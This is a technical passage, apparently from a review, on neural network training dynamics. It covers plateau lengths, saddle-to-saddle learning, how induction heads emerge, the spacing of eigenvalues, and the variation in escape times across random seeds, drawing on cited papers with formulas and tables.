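Zucchet and colleagues also studied a task that needs two attention patterns. Each sequence lists pairs of tokens, such as Y I, A X, U R, Z Y and C A, and then repeats the first token of one pair. If the repeated token is Z, the correct answer is Y. Transformers typically solve this with an induction head. One attention layer attaches to each token the identity of the token before it, and a later layer then attends to the position right after an earlier copy of the current token.

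A four-layer transformer trained with Adam reached 5% accuracy after

0.55 · N_tokens^0.79 · N_pairs^2.25

steps, where N_tokens is the size of the vocabulary and N_pairs the number of pairs in the context. Doubling the number of pairs lengthened the wait almost fivefold. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that each of the two attention patterns contributes about one to the exponent, since the model has to learn both and each one is useful only if the other works. There was only one drop, and the attention scores in the third and fourth layers rose at the same time.

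*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) proves a law of this kind for a simplified two-layer transformer with N pairs in its context. The weights start at exactly zero, but the model still learns because uniform softmax attention outputs the average of the context, which includes the correct label. Three numbers describe the induction head. The output weight grows first, over a time proportional to N, because the correct label makes up about 1/N of the average. The second layer's attention grows next, over a time proportional to N², because its signal is of order 1/N² while the first layer still passes on very little of the right item. The first layer's attention follows soon afterwards, so both attention patterns form within the same order of time, which is compatible with the single drop that Zucchet and colleagues observed.

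The proof assumes gradient flow, perpendicular inputs and training of only these three numbers, though training all the weights gave very similar curves. The agreement between N² and the measured exponent of 2.25 may be partly accidental, because Zucchet and colleagues used Adam, which had considerably lowered the exponent of T in the task with one relevant token. Optimisation settings also matter in full language models, where induction heads form earlier with larger batches, according to *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025).

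Repetition also shortened the wait in the recall task, by up to a factor of four when the query token appeared several times in the context and by up to a factor of two when training favoured two particular query tokens. Too much repetition led the model to the wrong solution. If the query token appears at least twice, the most frequent value in the context is often the correct answer, but a model that learns to choose it fails on sequences without repetition. With heavy repetition, the training loss fell earlier than it did without repetition, but accuracy on sequences without repetition began to rise only late in training.

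### When copying replaces a shortcut

Repetition can also determine how long a model stays with an easier strategy. Liao and Liang (2026), in *Shortcut Before Circuit*, trained transformers with 26 million weights on documents of 45 to 55 short statements, each assigning a value to an attribute of some entity. One of these values changes partway through the document. The old value appears 3 to 16 times, depending on the run, and the new value appears once. Each document ends with a query for the current value.

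Every statement has four tokens, so the distance from the new value to the end of the document depends only on the number of statements in between. A model can therefore ignore the query and always copy the value at one particular distance. If there are k equally likely distances, this shortcut is correct in 1/k of the documents. In two configurations with three possible distances, the models stayed on a plateau with an accuracy of 0.325, just below the shortcut's ceiling of 0.333. With seven or nine possible distances, Liao and Liang measured plateaus at 70% to 73% of the 1/k ceiling.

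They used the steepest relative fall in the training loss to date when copying by entity and attribute took over. The table gives the average step for each number of repetitions, over five ranges of distance. It omits three runs from the third seed, at 12 and 16 repetitions, because the fall was too small to locate reliably.

| Planned repetitions of the old value | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
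|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5,500 | 6,100 | 4,220 |
| 5 | 1,740 | 2,660 | 1,960 |
| 8 | 740 | 1,180 | 820 |
| 12 | 400 | 420 | 400 |
| 16 | 400 | 400 | 375 |

Going from 3 to 12 repetitions made the takeover about 13 times earlier, a much stronger effect than the B^(−0.99) of the simple model. An important difference between the two experiments is that Liao and Liang repeat the outdated value, not the answer. Their models predict every token in the document, so each repetition probably gives them more training in copying the value that belongs to a given entity and attribute. More repetitions also leave room for fewer facts, so there was less to search through. The average document mentioned about 28 different combinations of entity and attribute with 3 repetitions and about 11 with 12. The timings do not separate these two effects.

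The distance between the new value and the query had no consistent effect on when copying took over. With 16 repetitions, copying took over by about step 400 at every distance. With 3 repetitions, it took over between steps 1,900 and 9,600, but not reliably later at longer distances.

With only two repetitions, four of five configurations had not learned to copy after 12,000 steps. Three of them were still using the shortcut, and the fourth had not learned it.

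The initial size of the attention scores also mattered, but only when there was little repetition. Liao and Liang normalised the queries and keys and multiplied each by a trainable gain that started at 2. Starting the gain at 1 makes the initial scores four times smaller. With this smaller gain and 16 repetitions, both runs still learned to copy within 1,000 steps. With 3 repetitions, neither run learned to copy in 16,000 steps, though both runs with the larger gain did so by step 5,000. By the end of the failed runs, the gains had grown large enough to allow sharply focused attention, so a limit on the scores does not explain the failure. A weak signal from the data and small initial scores could compound each other, as small factors do near the zero fixed point, but two seeds at two gains are too few to test this.

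## Predicting later plateaus from the spacing of eigenvalues

A drop can end in another plateau because training moves from one saddle to the next. The smallest example has two patterns in the data and a separate pair of weights for each:

L = ½(s₁ − a₁b₁)² + ½(s₂ − a₂b₂)².

Here s₁ and s₂ are the strengths of the patterns, with s₁ > s₂. The pairs do not interact, so each product follows its own logistic curve. If all four weights start at ε = 0.01 and the strengths are 1 and 0.5, the products reach half their final values after about 4.6 and 8.5 time units.

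Between these times, a₁b₁ is close to 1 while a₂ and b₂ are still close to zero. Any point with a₁b₁ = 1 and a₂ = b₂ = 0 is a saddle, because the first pair has no error left and the second is at its zero fixed point, from which small deviations grow at the rate s₂. The loss there is ½s₂² = 0.125, a fifth of its initial value of 0.625.

With these numbers, the second plateau is visible but short. The loss falls at up to 0.30 per time unit during the first drop, about 0.02 around t = 6, and up to 0.04 during the second drop. Starting the weights at 0.0001 makes the plateau much clearer, with about 5 time units between the first product reaching 90% of its final value and the second reaching 10%. If s₂ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the half-way times for ε = 0.01 are 4.6 and 5.1, so the second product rises before the first has finished and the two drops merge.

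### What the spacing determines

For small ε, a pattern of strength s reaches its half-way point after roughly (1/s) ln(1/ε). The largest strength therefore sets the length of the first plateau. The extra wait for the next pattern is about

(1/s₂ − 1/s₁) ln(1/ε),

which is s₁/s₂ − 1 times the first wait. If s₂/s₁ is 0.5, the extra wait is about as long as the first one, and if the ratio is 0.9, it is about a ninth as long. Patterns of equal strength drop together, however small ε is.

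A positive extra wait does not guarantee a visible plateau, because each drop also takes time. For s₁ = 1, the table shows how small the initial scale has to be for the first product to reach 90% of its final value before the second reaches 10%.

| s₂ | Half-way time of the second product, ε = 0.01 | Initial scale needed to separate the drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.1 | Below 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 0.7 | 6.3 | Below 0.001 |
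| 0.5 | 8.5 | Below 0.02 |
| 0.25 | 15.6 | Below 0.06 |

Ordinary initial scales are far above 10⁻¹⁰, so two patterns of nearly equal strength produce a single drop in practice.

### How the solution of a narrow network becomes a saddle

The saddle in the example is the best solution for a network that can learn only one pattern. Zhang and colleagues proved a similar result for any layer that sums over units. If a network with H − 1 units is at a fixed point, one can always add a unit so that the larger network computes the same function and is also at a fixed point.

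The most general way to add a unit while keeping the gradients at zero is to copy an existing one. The copy gets the same inner weights u, and the two units split the outer weights v, with the copy taking γv and the original (1 − γ)v. The output is unchanged, and so are the errors on all the training examples. The gradient for the copy's outer weights equals the original unit's, and the gradient for its inner weights is γ times the original unit's. Both are zero because the original gradients were zero. Fukumizu and Amari found this construction for fully connected networks, but it also works for softmax attention heads.

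Another way is to add a unit whose weights are zero, provided that a unit with zero inner weights outputs zero for every input. Softmax heads do not meet this condition. However, if a transformer's heads have separate value and output matrices, a head in which both are zero has zero gradient in all four of its matrices, so it can stay at zero when the rest of the transformer is at a fixed point.

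Zhang and colleagues added two ways to construct a new unit. If doubling a unit's inner weights doubles its output, as with ReLU neurons, the new unit can be a rescaled copy of an existing one. If a unit's output is linear in its inner weights, the new unit can be a combination of several existing units. The saddles in their simulations either came from one of these constructions or had units at zero.

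The new fixed point can be a saddle even if the old one was the narrow network's global minimum. In the example, a network with one pair of weights cannot get below a loss of 0.125, but a second pair adds a direction in which the loss decreases. In deep linear networks the fixed point is always a saddle if the larger network can reach zero loss. In other networks this holds under mild conditions, and otherwise the point may be a local minimum.

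These constructions also suggest that, during a plateau, the model is computing something that a smaller network of the same type could compute. Zhang and colleagues have not shown that their list of fixed points is complete, so a plateau in a real run may not have this form.

### Invariant manifolds between saddles

An invariant manifold is a set of weight settings that gradient flow never leaves once there. For example, two units with identical weights receive identical gradients, so they stay identical. A unit with all its weights at zero stays at zero if it meets the condition above. Two ReLU neurons with proportional weights stay proportional, and linear units whose weights are linearly dependent stay dependent.

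On each of these manifolds, the network can compute only functions that a narrower network can also compute. For instance, one unit with doubled outer weights can replace two identical units. Zhang and colleagues use the term "effective width" for the number of units that the narrower network needs.

The manifolds connect the saddles. Suppose training is at a saddle with an effective width of one, and a small push moves just one more unit away from zero. The other units still satisfy their constraints, so the weights travel along the manifold of effective width two until they reach a fixed point on it. If the task needs more than two units, this fixed point is generally another saddle, and the next push begins the next stage.

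A random start does not lie exactly on such a manifold. All the weights are slightly away from zero and begin to grow. Training stays near the path only if it starts near a manifold with too few effective units for the task and one direction or unit then grows much faster than the rest. In networks with tanh neurons, the weights line up in one direction early in training, as in a linear network, but aligned tanh neurons of different sizes do not form an invariant manifold. Zhang and colleagues therefore do not expect these networks to pass near one saddle after another in general.

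Plateaus can appear later in training even if it does not start near a saddle. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues initialized linear networks with large low-rank weights plus a small random perturbation. The loss fell exponentially from the start, then went through plateaus and drops. This resembles a transformer in which some matrices have already grown while others are still small. Later plateaus need a small deviation that has yet to grow, but not small weights throughout.

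### How far the other directions have grown

In a linear network with many units, the strengths s₁, s₂ and so on are the singular values of the input–output correlation matrix, the average of yxᵀ over the training examples, where x is the input and y the target. Zhang and colleagues proved how far training separates these directions during the first escape. The inner weights u and outer weights v all start at scale ε, and while they are small, they follow

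dv/dt = Σu and du/dt = Σᵀv,

where Σ is the correlation matrix. Along the k-th pair of singular vectors, the weights grow as e^(s_k t).

Assume that the largest singular value is unique. The part of the weights along it reaches ordinary size at about T = (1/s₁) ln(1/ε). By then the next part has grown by a factor of e^(s₂T), which equals ε^(−s₂/s₁). Since it started at about ε, the remaining directions have size

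ε^(1 − s₂/s₁)

when the strongest direction is learned. With ε = 0.01, this is 0.1 for a ratio of 0.5, as in the diagonal transformer, and 0.63 for a ratio of 0.9. The network's output depends on the product of the two layers, so the second pattern contributes about the square of these numbers. That is 0.01 in the first case, or 2% of its target of 0.5. In the second it is 0.40, or 44% of its target of 0.9. The exact logistic curve gives a somewhat smaller contribution, about 0.28, in the second case, because growth slows as the weights approach their final size.

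If r singular values tie for the largest, the theorem treats their directions as one group, and s₂ in the formula becomes the next value below the group. The weights then have rank r after the first escape, and the network skips the saddles with smaller effective widths. The formula gives only the order of magnitude, because the random initialization also determines how much of the initial weights lies along each direction.

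The theorem covers only the first escape. Near the next saddle, the same equations apply once the directions already learned are removed from the correlation matrix. Zhang and colleagues use this to argue that the process repeats, but they note that a proof for the whole trajectory exists only for diagonal linear networks with a vanishingly small initial scale. A linear network has a different fixed point for each subset of patterns it could have learned, and predicting which one training visits next is still an open problem in the general case.

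Zhang and colleagues checked this on real data by training two-layer networks with 1,000 hidden units to tell two handwritten digits apart, starting from weights of about 10⁻⁶. For the digits 0 and 1, the singular values that govern the first and second plateaus were 4.20 and 3.90. For 3 and 5, which look more alike, they were 4.62 and 1.38, and the second plateau was longer. The second value in each pair comes from the reduced matrix. It cannot be taken as the second singular value of the original matrix, because pixels are correlated with each other.

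### Flattening the spectrum

Zhang and colleagues then varied the spacing directly. They used data with three patterns whose singular values followed a power law, n^(−κ) for n = 1, 2 and 3, rescaled to add up to one. A smaller κ brings the three values closer together, and at κ = 0 they are equal. In a linear network with 100 units, lowering κ shortened the plateaus. At κ = 0, only the initial plateau remained, and the network then learned all three patterns at once.

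The rescaling affects the first plateau because the values must add up to one, so flattening the spectrum also lowers the largest value. The table gives the half-way times that the two-weight formula predicts for ε = 0.01.

| κ | Singular values | Half-way times |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55, 0.27, 0.18 | 7.9, 14.5, 20.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.44, 0.31, 0.25 | 9.6, 13.0, 15.5 |
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 12.2, 12.2, 12.2 |

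By this calculation, a flat spectrum makes the first drop come about 50% later and the last about 40% earlier. Flattening a spectrum removes later plateaus, but it can lengthen the one at zero if it lowers the largest value.

In linear attention with 25 heads, equal singular values shortened the later plateaus but did not remove them. The heads still escaped one at a time because the random seed gave them different starting sizes. They differ from linear units in this respect because each head has three small factors instead of two, so even a modest difference in starting size is enough to make them escape at separate times.

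When each direction is a product of three equal weights that follow dw/dt = sw², the direction with rate s₁ escapes at time 1/(s₁ε). By then, the weights in a direction with a smaller rate s₂ have reached only ε/(1 − s₂/s₁). For ε = 0.01 and s₂/s₁ = 0.9, that is 0.1, compared with 0.63 for a product of two weights. Products of three small weights therefore show separate drops at spacings where products of two would show only one.

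### Merged and separate query and key matrices

*Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) works out the later plateaus for a task that language models also face, inferring a rule from examples in the input. Each training sequence contains N pairs of an input vector x and a number y, followed by a new vector x_q. Every y in a sequence is the dot product w · x, where w is a hidden vector that changes from one sequence to the next. To predict the y that belongs to x_q, the model must work out the rule from the pairs.

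Many theoretical studies merge the query and key matrices of each head into a single matrix. The model then has only two kinds of fixed point, the unstable one at zero and the global minimum, and the loss drops once. Zhang and colleagues showed why by rewriting the model as a two-layer linear network. Its input is a list of products of x_q with the average of yx over the examples, and its output is a single number. The input–output correlation matrix therefore has only one row and one nonzero singular value, which leaves nothing to learn in a second stage.

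This singular value is the Frobenius norm of Λ², where Λ is the covariance matrix of the input vectors, and the wait is about ln(1/ε) divided by this value. For four-dimensional inputs whose covariance matrix has eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the singular value is about 0.19.

With separate query and key matrices, as in practical transformers, the model has 2^D fixed points that compute different functions, where D is the number of entries in each input vector. Each fixed point corresponds to learning a different subset of the eigenvectors of Λ. Starting from small weights, training visits only D + 1 of these points, as the model learns the eigenvectors one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue to the smallest. Eigenvectors of a covariance matrix are also called principal components, and at the m-th stage the model approximately performs regression on the first m of them.

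When the query and key matrices have rank one, each head learns one component, and its value weight v follows

dv/dt = λ²v² − (a term that stops the growth),

where λ is the eigenvalue of that component. This is the equation for three small weights with a target strength of λ², so the time to learn a component scales as λ⁻². Zhang and colleagues also derived the loss at each saddle. The table shows these values for their experiment, with the four eigenvalues above and 31 examples per sequence.

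| Component | Eigenvalue | Loss before it is learned | Time to learn it, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.38 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 16 |

After the fourth drop, the loss is 0.14 rather than zero, because 31 examples do not determine the covariance of the inputs exactly. The plateaus in the simulated loss curves were close to the predicted heights, and the later plateaus lasted longer. The last drop is the smallest, at about 0.07, so a run that stops early may miss it with little sign of this in the loss.

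The rank of the query and key matrices changes the number of visible plateaus. A head of rank R contains R pairs of query and key vectors that share a single value weight. Once this weight has grown, the other pairs receive larger gradients and escape quickly. In an experiment with eight components, heads of rank one produced eight plateaus, heads of rank two produced four clear ones, and heads of rank four produced two. A head's rank is usually the model's width divided by the number of heads, which is far greater than four. A large transformer might therefore learn many components with each new head, with only brief pauses between them.

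Zhang and colleagues repeated the first two experiments with softmax attention. The merged version again had one drop and the separate version had several, although between those drops training slowed and the loss was not completely flat. The result supports the distinction between merged and separate matrices, but the models had a single attention layer, so it does not show how the distinction affects training in deep networks.

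### An exact learning time for each input eigenvalue

In *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers*, Mainali and Teixeira (2025) solved a related model exactly. Their model also merges the query and key matrices, but y is a vector with as many entries as x. The input–output correlation therefore has several singular values, so the loss can drop several times even with merged matrices.

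For each eigenvalue s of the input covariance, the model has one weight p in its output matrix and one weight q in its merged query–key matrix. If they start equal, their product a = pq follows a logistic curve, and the time to learn it is about

t = ln(1/(s^∞ a₀)) / (2ηPs²),

where a₀ is the starting value of the product, η is the learning rate and P is the number of different tasks in the training set. The quantity s^∞ is the reciprocal of the product's final value and is close to s when the context is long.

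In the spacing formulas, the growth rates for such a model are the squares of the input eigenvalues, because the variance of the inputs enters once through the examples in the context and once through the query. Halving an eigenvalue therefore makes the wait four times as long, apart from the logarithm. An eigenvalue ratio of 0.9 becomes a growth-rate ratio of 0.81, and with ε = 0.01 the remaining direction has size 0.42 at the first drop instead of 0.63. A ratio of 0.5 becomes 0.25, which leaves a size of 0.03.

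The simulated weights and loss curve closely followed the formulas. But the derivation makes the strong assumptions that the weight matrices, the input covariance and all the tasks share the same eigenvectors, and that the context is long. Mainali and Teixeira also note that the training loss of a transformer that showed grokking on modular arithmetic has a similar shape. This is weak evidence for the theory, because many mechanisms produce a plateau followed by a drop, and the shape does not show whether the waits scale as 1/s².

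### A broader input spectrum that shortens a plateau

One result seems to contradict all this. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, found that the plateau shortened as the eigenvalues of the input covariance spread out. Their student network had two hidden units with a sigmoid-like activation function and learned to imitate a teacher network of the same size. Half of the input directions had variance 1 − Δ/2 and the other half 1 + Δ/2, so changing the spread Δ kept the average at 1.

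The contradiction disappears because the student was at the fixed point that Saad and Solla had described, where the hidden units are still alike, and was not waiting to learn a second pattern after a first. At that fixed point, the growth rate of the difference between the units matters, not the ratio between the growth rates of two patterns.

Worschech and Rosenow (2024), in *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra*, derived this rate for small learning rates. The length of the plateau is approximately

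τ (D + ln(1/σ) + ½ ln N),

where σ is the initial scale, N is the number of inputs, D is a constant of order one, and 1/τ is the growth rate. It has the same form as the general escape formula. If the teacher's units are uncorrelated and the average eigenvalue is fixed, τ is inversely proportional to the average of the squared eigenvalues. Input directions with high variance count twice, because the weights along them change faster and also affect the output more.

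Spreading out the eigenvalues around a fixed average always raises the average of their squares. With variances of 0.5 and 1.5, the average square rises from 1 to 1.25, so τ is 20% shorter than with equal variances. With 0.1 and 1.9, it rises to 1.81, and τ is 45% shorter. Worschech and Rosenow used covariances whose eigenvalues follow a power law, and found that the plateau shrank as the number L of different eigenvalues increased, until it disappeared. For large networks and many eigenvalues, τ scales as M²/(ηL), where M is the number of hidden units, so doubling L halves τ and doubling M quadruples it.

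Yoshida and Okada's measurement may have exaggerated how much a broader spectrum shortens the plateau. They counted the network as on a plateau whenever the logarithm of its loss fell at less than half its final speed. A broader spectrum also slows the final stage, which depends on the smallest eigenvalue, so the threshold falls and less of the training counts as plateau. The growth rate that Worschech and Rosenow derived does not depend on this threshold, so the shortening is real.

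A broad spectrum shortens the early plateau but slows the later part of training. Consistent with the earlier results, directions with little variance are learned last, and with a power-law spectrum the error eventually falls as a power of time instead of exponentially. For eigenvalues proportional to 1/l², where l is their rank by size, the error falls as the inverse square root of time, so halving it requires four times as much training time.

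Yoshida and Okada also varied the average variance of the inputs. Lowering it made the plateau longer but reduced the loss at which it occurred, making it harder to see. They suggest this is why plateaus seem rare with data such as MNIST, whose average input variance is about 0.11. Plateaus are obvious with Iris, a small dataset of flower measurements whose average input variance is about 16.

The results therefore concern different plateaus and different matrices, as the table shows.

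| Source and model | Plateau | Matrix that sets its length | Effect of a wider spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, linear networks | Between the drops for two patterns | Input–output correlation | Longer |
| Zhang and colleagues, in-context regression with separate matrices | Between the drops for two components | Input covariance, squared | Longer |
| Mainali and Teixeira, linear transformer | Between the drops for two eigenvalues | Input covariance, squared | Longer |
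| Yoshida and Okada, two hidden units | While the hidden units are still alike | Input covariance | Shorter |

### Estimating the spacing in a training run

The derivative of the loss with respect to B = W_Qᵀ W_K, which gives an estimate of the time left on a transformer's plateau, can also be used to estimate whether the next direction will produce a separate drop. The estimate uses the derivative's two largest singular values, σ₁ and σ₂, where σ₂ is the growth rate of the next direction. If W_Q and W_K currently have size δ along both directions, the second will have grown to about δ^(1 − σ₂/σ₁) when the first escapes. With δ = 0.05 and σ₂/σ₁ = 0.6, this is 0.3. The second direction then contributes about 0.09 to the attention scores while the first contributes about 1, so a separate drop is likely. With a ratio of 0.9, the size would be 0.74, and the two would probably appear as one drop.

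This prediction applies the result for linear networks to a single head, so it is a rough guide at best. It assumes that only two small matrices are multiplied together, and it holds only until the loss drops, because learning the first direction changes the model's errors, which can raise or lower σ₂. Heads with similar values of σ₁ may also escape together, so the comparison has to include the directions in every head, not just one.

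The prediction can fail completely under a different optimiser. Muon, an optimiser that has sped up the training of large models, sets all the singular values of each weight matrix's gradient to one and keeps the singular vectors. *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics* (Rhee, Simon and Karkada, 2026) studies a version without momentum on the problem of factoring a target matrix into two trainable ones. Gradient descent on this problem produces the familiar sequence of plateaus, with the strongest pattern learned first. Under Muon, once the weights have lined up with each other and with the target, every singular value of each weight matrix grows by the learning rate η at every step, whatever its current size or target value.

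With Muon, a pattern of strength s is complete when both of its weights reach √s, which takes about √s/η steps. At η = 0.01, patterns of strength 1 and 0.5 take about 100 and 71 steps, so the weaker pattern finishes first, and no saddle separates the two. Rhee and colleagues support these claims with calculations and simulations but not a full proof, and they did not train transformers. But the mechanism depends only on how Muon rescales the gradient, so σ₂/σ₁ is a poor guide to when the next drop will come in a run that uses Muon.

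## Estimating the spread between random seeds

How much a lucky seed shortens a plateau depends on how the small weights grow. Suppose a weight grows exponentially at rate 1. If it starts at 0.01, it reaches 1 after ln 100, or 4.6 time units. If it starts at 0.02, it needs ln 50, or 3.9, which is only 15% less. The ratio between the two weights stays at 2, so when the larger one reaches 1, the other has reached 0.5.

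When three small weights multiply each other, the growth rate rises with the weights, as in dv/dt = v². Since 1/v then falls by 1 per time unit, the weight escapes at about t = 1/v(0). Doubling the starting weight from 0.01 to 0.02 therefore halves the escape time from about 100 to about 50. The larger weight reaches 1 at t = 49, when the smaller is still at 1/51, or about 0.02. Even a 10% larger start leaves a wide gap. If the weights start at 0.011 and 0.01, the second has reached only about 0.1 when the first reaches 1.

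Initial weights are random, so the wait varies between seeds. If the starting size is the absolute value of a normal draw with standard deviation 0.01, the middle half of seeds waits between 4.5 and 5.7 time units under exponential growth. The standard deviation of the wait is about 1.1 divided by the growth rate at any initial scale. A smaller scale lengthens the wait, so the spread becomes smaller relative to it. Under dv/dt = v², the middle half of seeds waits between 87 and 314 time units, and the spread is the same fraction of the typical wait at every initial scale. The average wait over all seeds is infinite, because draws very close to zero have extremely long waits and are not rare enough to keep the average finite.

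### One head grows alone

The same calculation applies to linear attention. Zhang and colleagues, in their general theory of saddle-to-saddle dynamics, consider a layer of units whose output is

f(x) = Σ_i v_i u_iᵀ Z(x) u_i.

In linear attention, each unit is a head, u_i contains its query and key weights, v_i is its value weight, and Z(x) depends only on the input. Let M be the average of yZ(x) over the training examples, where y is the target. While all the weights are small, gradient flow on the squared loss gives approximately

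dv_i/dt = u_iᵀ M u_i and du_i/dt = 2v_i M u_i.

Their proposition assumes that M is symmetric with both positive and negative eigenvalues, and that all the weights start as independent normal draws with a small standard deviation ε. Under these assumptions, when one unit's weights reach ordinary size, the weights of all the other units are almost surely still of order ε. Linear attention always meets the eigenvalue condition, because reversing the sign of all the query weights reverses the sign of every attention score.

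A scaling argument explains the result. The right-hand sides of the equations contain only products of two weights, so a head that starts with weights ten times smaller follows the same path at a tenth of the scale and takes ten times as long. Each head's escape time is therefore a random number divided by ε, and the gaps between heads are also of order 1/ε. When the first head escapes, the second is still far from its escape time, so its weights have grown only by a factor independent of ε.

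The head that escapes first is roughly the one with the largest initial weights, but the direction of those weights matters too. A head whose query and key weights happen to lie along a strongly growing eigenvector can overtake a head with slightly larger weights.

The proposition covers only the early phase of training, with one scalar output and no softmax.

The weights on the plateau between two drops can indicate what separates the drops. If the spacing of eigenvalues separates them, many units share a few directions and the weight matrices have low rank. If the random initialisation separates them, a few units have large weights and the rest have weights near zero. In the second case, a different seed can change the length of the plateau considerably.

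### More heads or more width

With more heads, the largest starting value is likely to be larger, and the next largest is likely to be closer to it. Both effects shorten plateaus. The table shows this for heads that follow dv/dt = v² independently, with starting values drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.01.

| Number of heads | Median wait for the first head | Middle half of seeds | Median wait for the second head |
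|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95 | 67 to 148 | 266 |
| 10 | 55 | 46 to 66 | 72 |
| 100 | 37 | 34 to 41 | 42 |

The gap between the first two escapes falls from 171 time units with two heads to about 5 with 100 heads. The spread between seeds also shrinks, because the largest of many draws varies less than a single draw. Real heads interact once the first has escaped, so the last column is only a rough guide.

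In a linear network, all units grow along the strongest pattern at the same rate, and their contributions add up. With H units, the product starts at about Hε²/2, and the logistic formula gives a wait of (1/2s) ln(2s/(Hε²)), where s is the strength of the pattern. Ten times as many units shorten this wait by (ln 10)/2s. For s = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, the wait falls from 13.0 time units with 10 units to 11.9 with 100. The time between learning one pattern and the next barely changes, because it depends on the strengths of the patterns. With many units, the seed also matters little, because the sum averages over many draws. The standard deviation of the wait falls from about 1.1 time units with one unit to 0.07 with a hundred.

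Zhang and colleagues confirmed the contrast in simulations on data with three patterns of unequal strength. Adding heads shortened the plateaus of linear attention, while adding units had little effect on the loss curves of linear networks. In another set of simulations, they gave linear attention 10 heads, instead of the 50 units they used elsewhere, because its plateaus became very short with many heads.

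The prediction assumes that the initial scale does not change with the number of heads. In the calculation above, going from 10 to 100 heads multiplies the largest start by only about 1.5, so a training recipe that shrinks the initial weights of larger models could cancel the gain. This may be one reason why Zucchet and colleagues found slightly longer plateaus in transformers with more heads, but they also did not tune the learning rate, and they used softmax attention, which the proposition does not cover.

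Experiments on fully connected networks also found that width helps unlucky seeds more than typical ones. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) measured training times on sparse parity, where the answer depends on whether a few of the input bits contain an odd or even number of ones. It used 1,000 runs for each width, from one hidden unit to three million. Extra units mainly removed the long tail of very slow runs. They did not speed up learning in proportion to their number, as they would if each unit searched for the answer independently. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) found that width helped more when the training set was limited. Wider networks needed less data and time and succeeded more often, which the paper attributes to a few neurons that happen to start in a good position.

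### A quadratic network with exponential growth

A quadratic activation function does not by itself make the seed so important. In *Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks*, Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues (2026) found that a network whose hidden units square their inputs escapes exponentially. A student network with p hidden units learns to imitate a teacher with p\* units, and training uses each random example for a single step. For very large inputs, a small set of differential equations describes the training exactly.

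The student's weight vectors first settle to a common length, which lowers the loss a little. The loss then plateaus until the student's weights line up with the teacher's. Each overlap ρ between a student unit and a teacher unit obeys dρ/dt = 8ρ/(pp\*), apart from much smaller terms, so the overlaps grow exponentially and independently of one another.

The student's weight vectors already have ordinary length at the start, and the output weights are fixed. Only the overlap is small, so its growth rate is constant. In the equations for linear attention, the value weight is also trained and starts small, so the growth rate starts near zero and rises with the weights.

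To compare students of different widths, Bocchi and colleagues increased the learning rate in proportion to p, as their numerical search for the fastest rate suggested. The average relative fall in loss on the plateau is then

4ε²(e^(16t/p\*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p\* − p/(p + 2)),

where ε is the standard deviation of the initial overlaps. The width p changes only the denominator. For p\* = 3 and ε = 0.01, the formula gives 1.35 time units until the loss has halved with three hidden units, and 1.26 with an unlimited number. The gain comes from having more units to draw from, since the unit that happens to start with the best overlap sets the pace.

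Gradient noise disappears in the limit of very large inputs, so the seed affects training only through the initial overlaps. With 10,000 inputs, six student units and three teacher units, the average of ten simulated runs closely followed the equations when all ten started from the same overlaps. Bocchi and colleagues did not report how much the wait before escape varies across different starting overlaps, so the experiment does not test a predicted spread.

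### A predicted long tail

Softmax attention magnifies small differences in its own way. In *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of N items, each with one of two labels, followed by a repeat of one of them whose label the model had to give. The model can copy the label from the context or memorise the labels of all K items in the training set.

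They reduced the attention head to two numbers: β, which measures how strongly the head attends to matching items, and w, which measures how strongly it passes on their labels. While copying is still weak, these follow

dw/dt = (c₁/N)(e^β − c₂w) and dβ/dt = (c₁/N) w e^β.

The factors c₁ and c₂ depend on how much the feed-forward block has memorised. If there are too many items to memorise, c₁ stays at ½, and a start at w = 0 and β = β₀ gives a wait of about

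N√(2π) e^(−β₀).

Apart from the c₂ term, these are the equations for softmax attention with one relevant token, and for β₀ = 0 they give the same wait, 1.25 divided by the initial rate. Changing the starting score β₀ multiplies the wait by some factor. If β₀ varies between seeds as a normal variable with standard deviation 0.5, the wait is at least 2.3 times the median for one seed in twenty, and the distribution of waits has a long upper tail.

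For each context length N, Nguyen and Reddy trained the transformer with about 100 seeds and recorded how long each run took to pass 95% accuracy at copying. The waits had a long tail, and their median grew in proportion to N, as predicted. But Nguyen and Reddy did not test how wide the distribution should be for a given spread of β₀. A direct check would be to measure β₀ in each run's initial matrices and plot the logarithm of the wait against it. The theory predicts a line with slope −1.

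With a limited number of items, the seed can determine whether the model learns to copy. As the feed-forward block memorises the labels, c₁ falls and the signal that trains attention weakens. If attention is slow to start learning, the signal may be gone before the model learns to copy. Nguyen and Reddy trained models from about 250 seeds near the critical number of items, about 10,000. Most either learned to copy fairly early or had not learned by the end of training, and few learned in between.

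Many more seeds failed to learn to copy when every context contained equal numbers of the two labels. With this balance, the point w = β = 0 became a saddle with two ways out. One led to copying, and the other led to a worse solution in which the head attends less to matching items.

### Ten seeds of each Pythia model

Baherwani and colleagues measured the spread in Pythia language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten training runs per size. Each run has checkpoints saved at the start, at powers of two up to step 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000.

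Each test is a single prompt with one correct next token. In the copying test, the prompt contains a string followed by the same string without its last token. A capability counts as learned if the model ranks the correct token as most likely at the last checkpoint. A binary search then finds the first checkpoint where the model does so. This method relies on the assumption that models do not lose a capability after learning it, which Baherwani and colleagues checked. They record the learning time as the midpoint between the first successful checkpoint and the one before it, so most of the recorded times are accurate only to about 500 steps.

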